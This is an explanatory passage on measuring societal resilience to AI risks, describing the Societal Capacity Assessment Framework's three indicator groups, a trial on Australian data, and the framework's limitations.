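Without a disaster to learn from, societies need some other way to tell whether their preparations work. Bengio and colleagues found efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-made content are not, and there is little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against AI risks. The benefits of resilience are also spread across society, so each company or agency has a reason to spend too little on it. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had awarded grants worth up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, only one of which is AI resilience.

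Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring a country's readiness directly, using three groups of indicators:

- **Vulnerability** covers conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers what a country can do straight after a shock, and includes emergency services and the speed at which organisations install patches.
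- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term changes, such as training security staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Developers could combine these measurements with tests of a model before deciding where and how to release it. A trial using public data on Australia identified possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practice across government. The trial could not show whether Australia was ready, because nobody had defined an adequate level of resilience or scored other countries for comparison. Some of the data were also out of date.

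The framework so far covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats. It describes a country at a single moment, and Gandhi and colleagues suggest adding data over time. Many of the indicators also measure preparation rather than results, and the two can differ. American schools, for example, trained more teachers without finding out whether students learned more. Patch adoption would be a good indicator to track first, because uninstalled patches left the NHS exposed in 2017 and still let attackers in during 2026.
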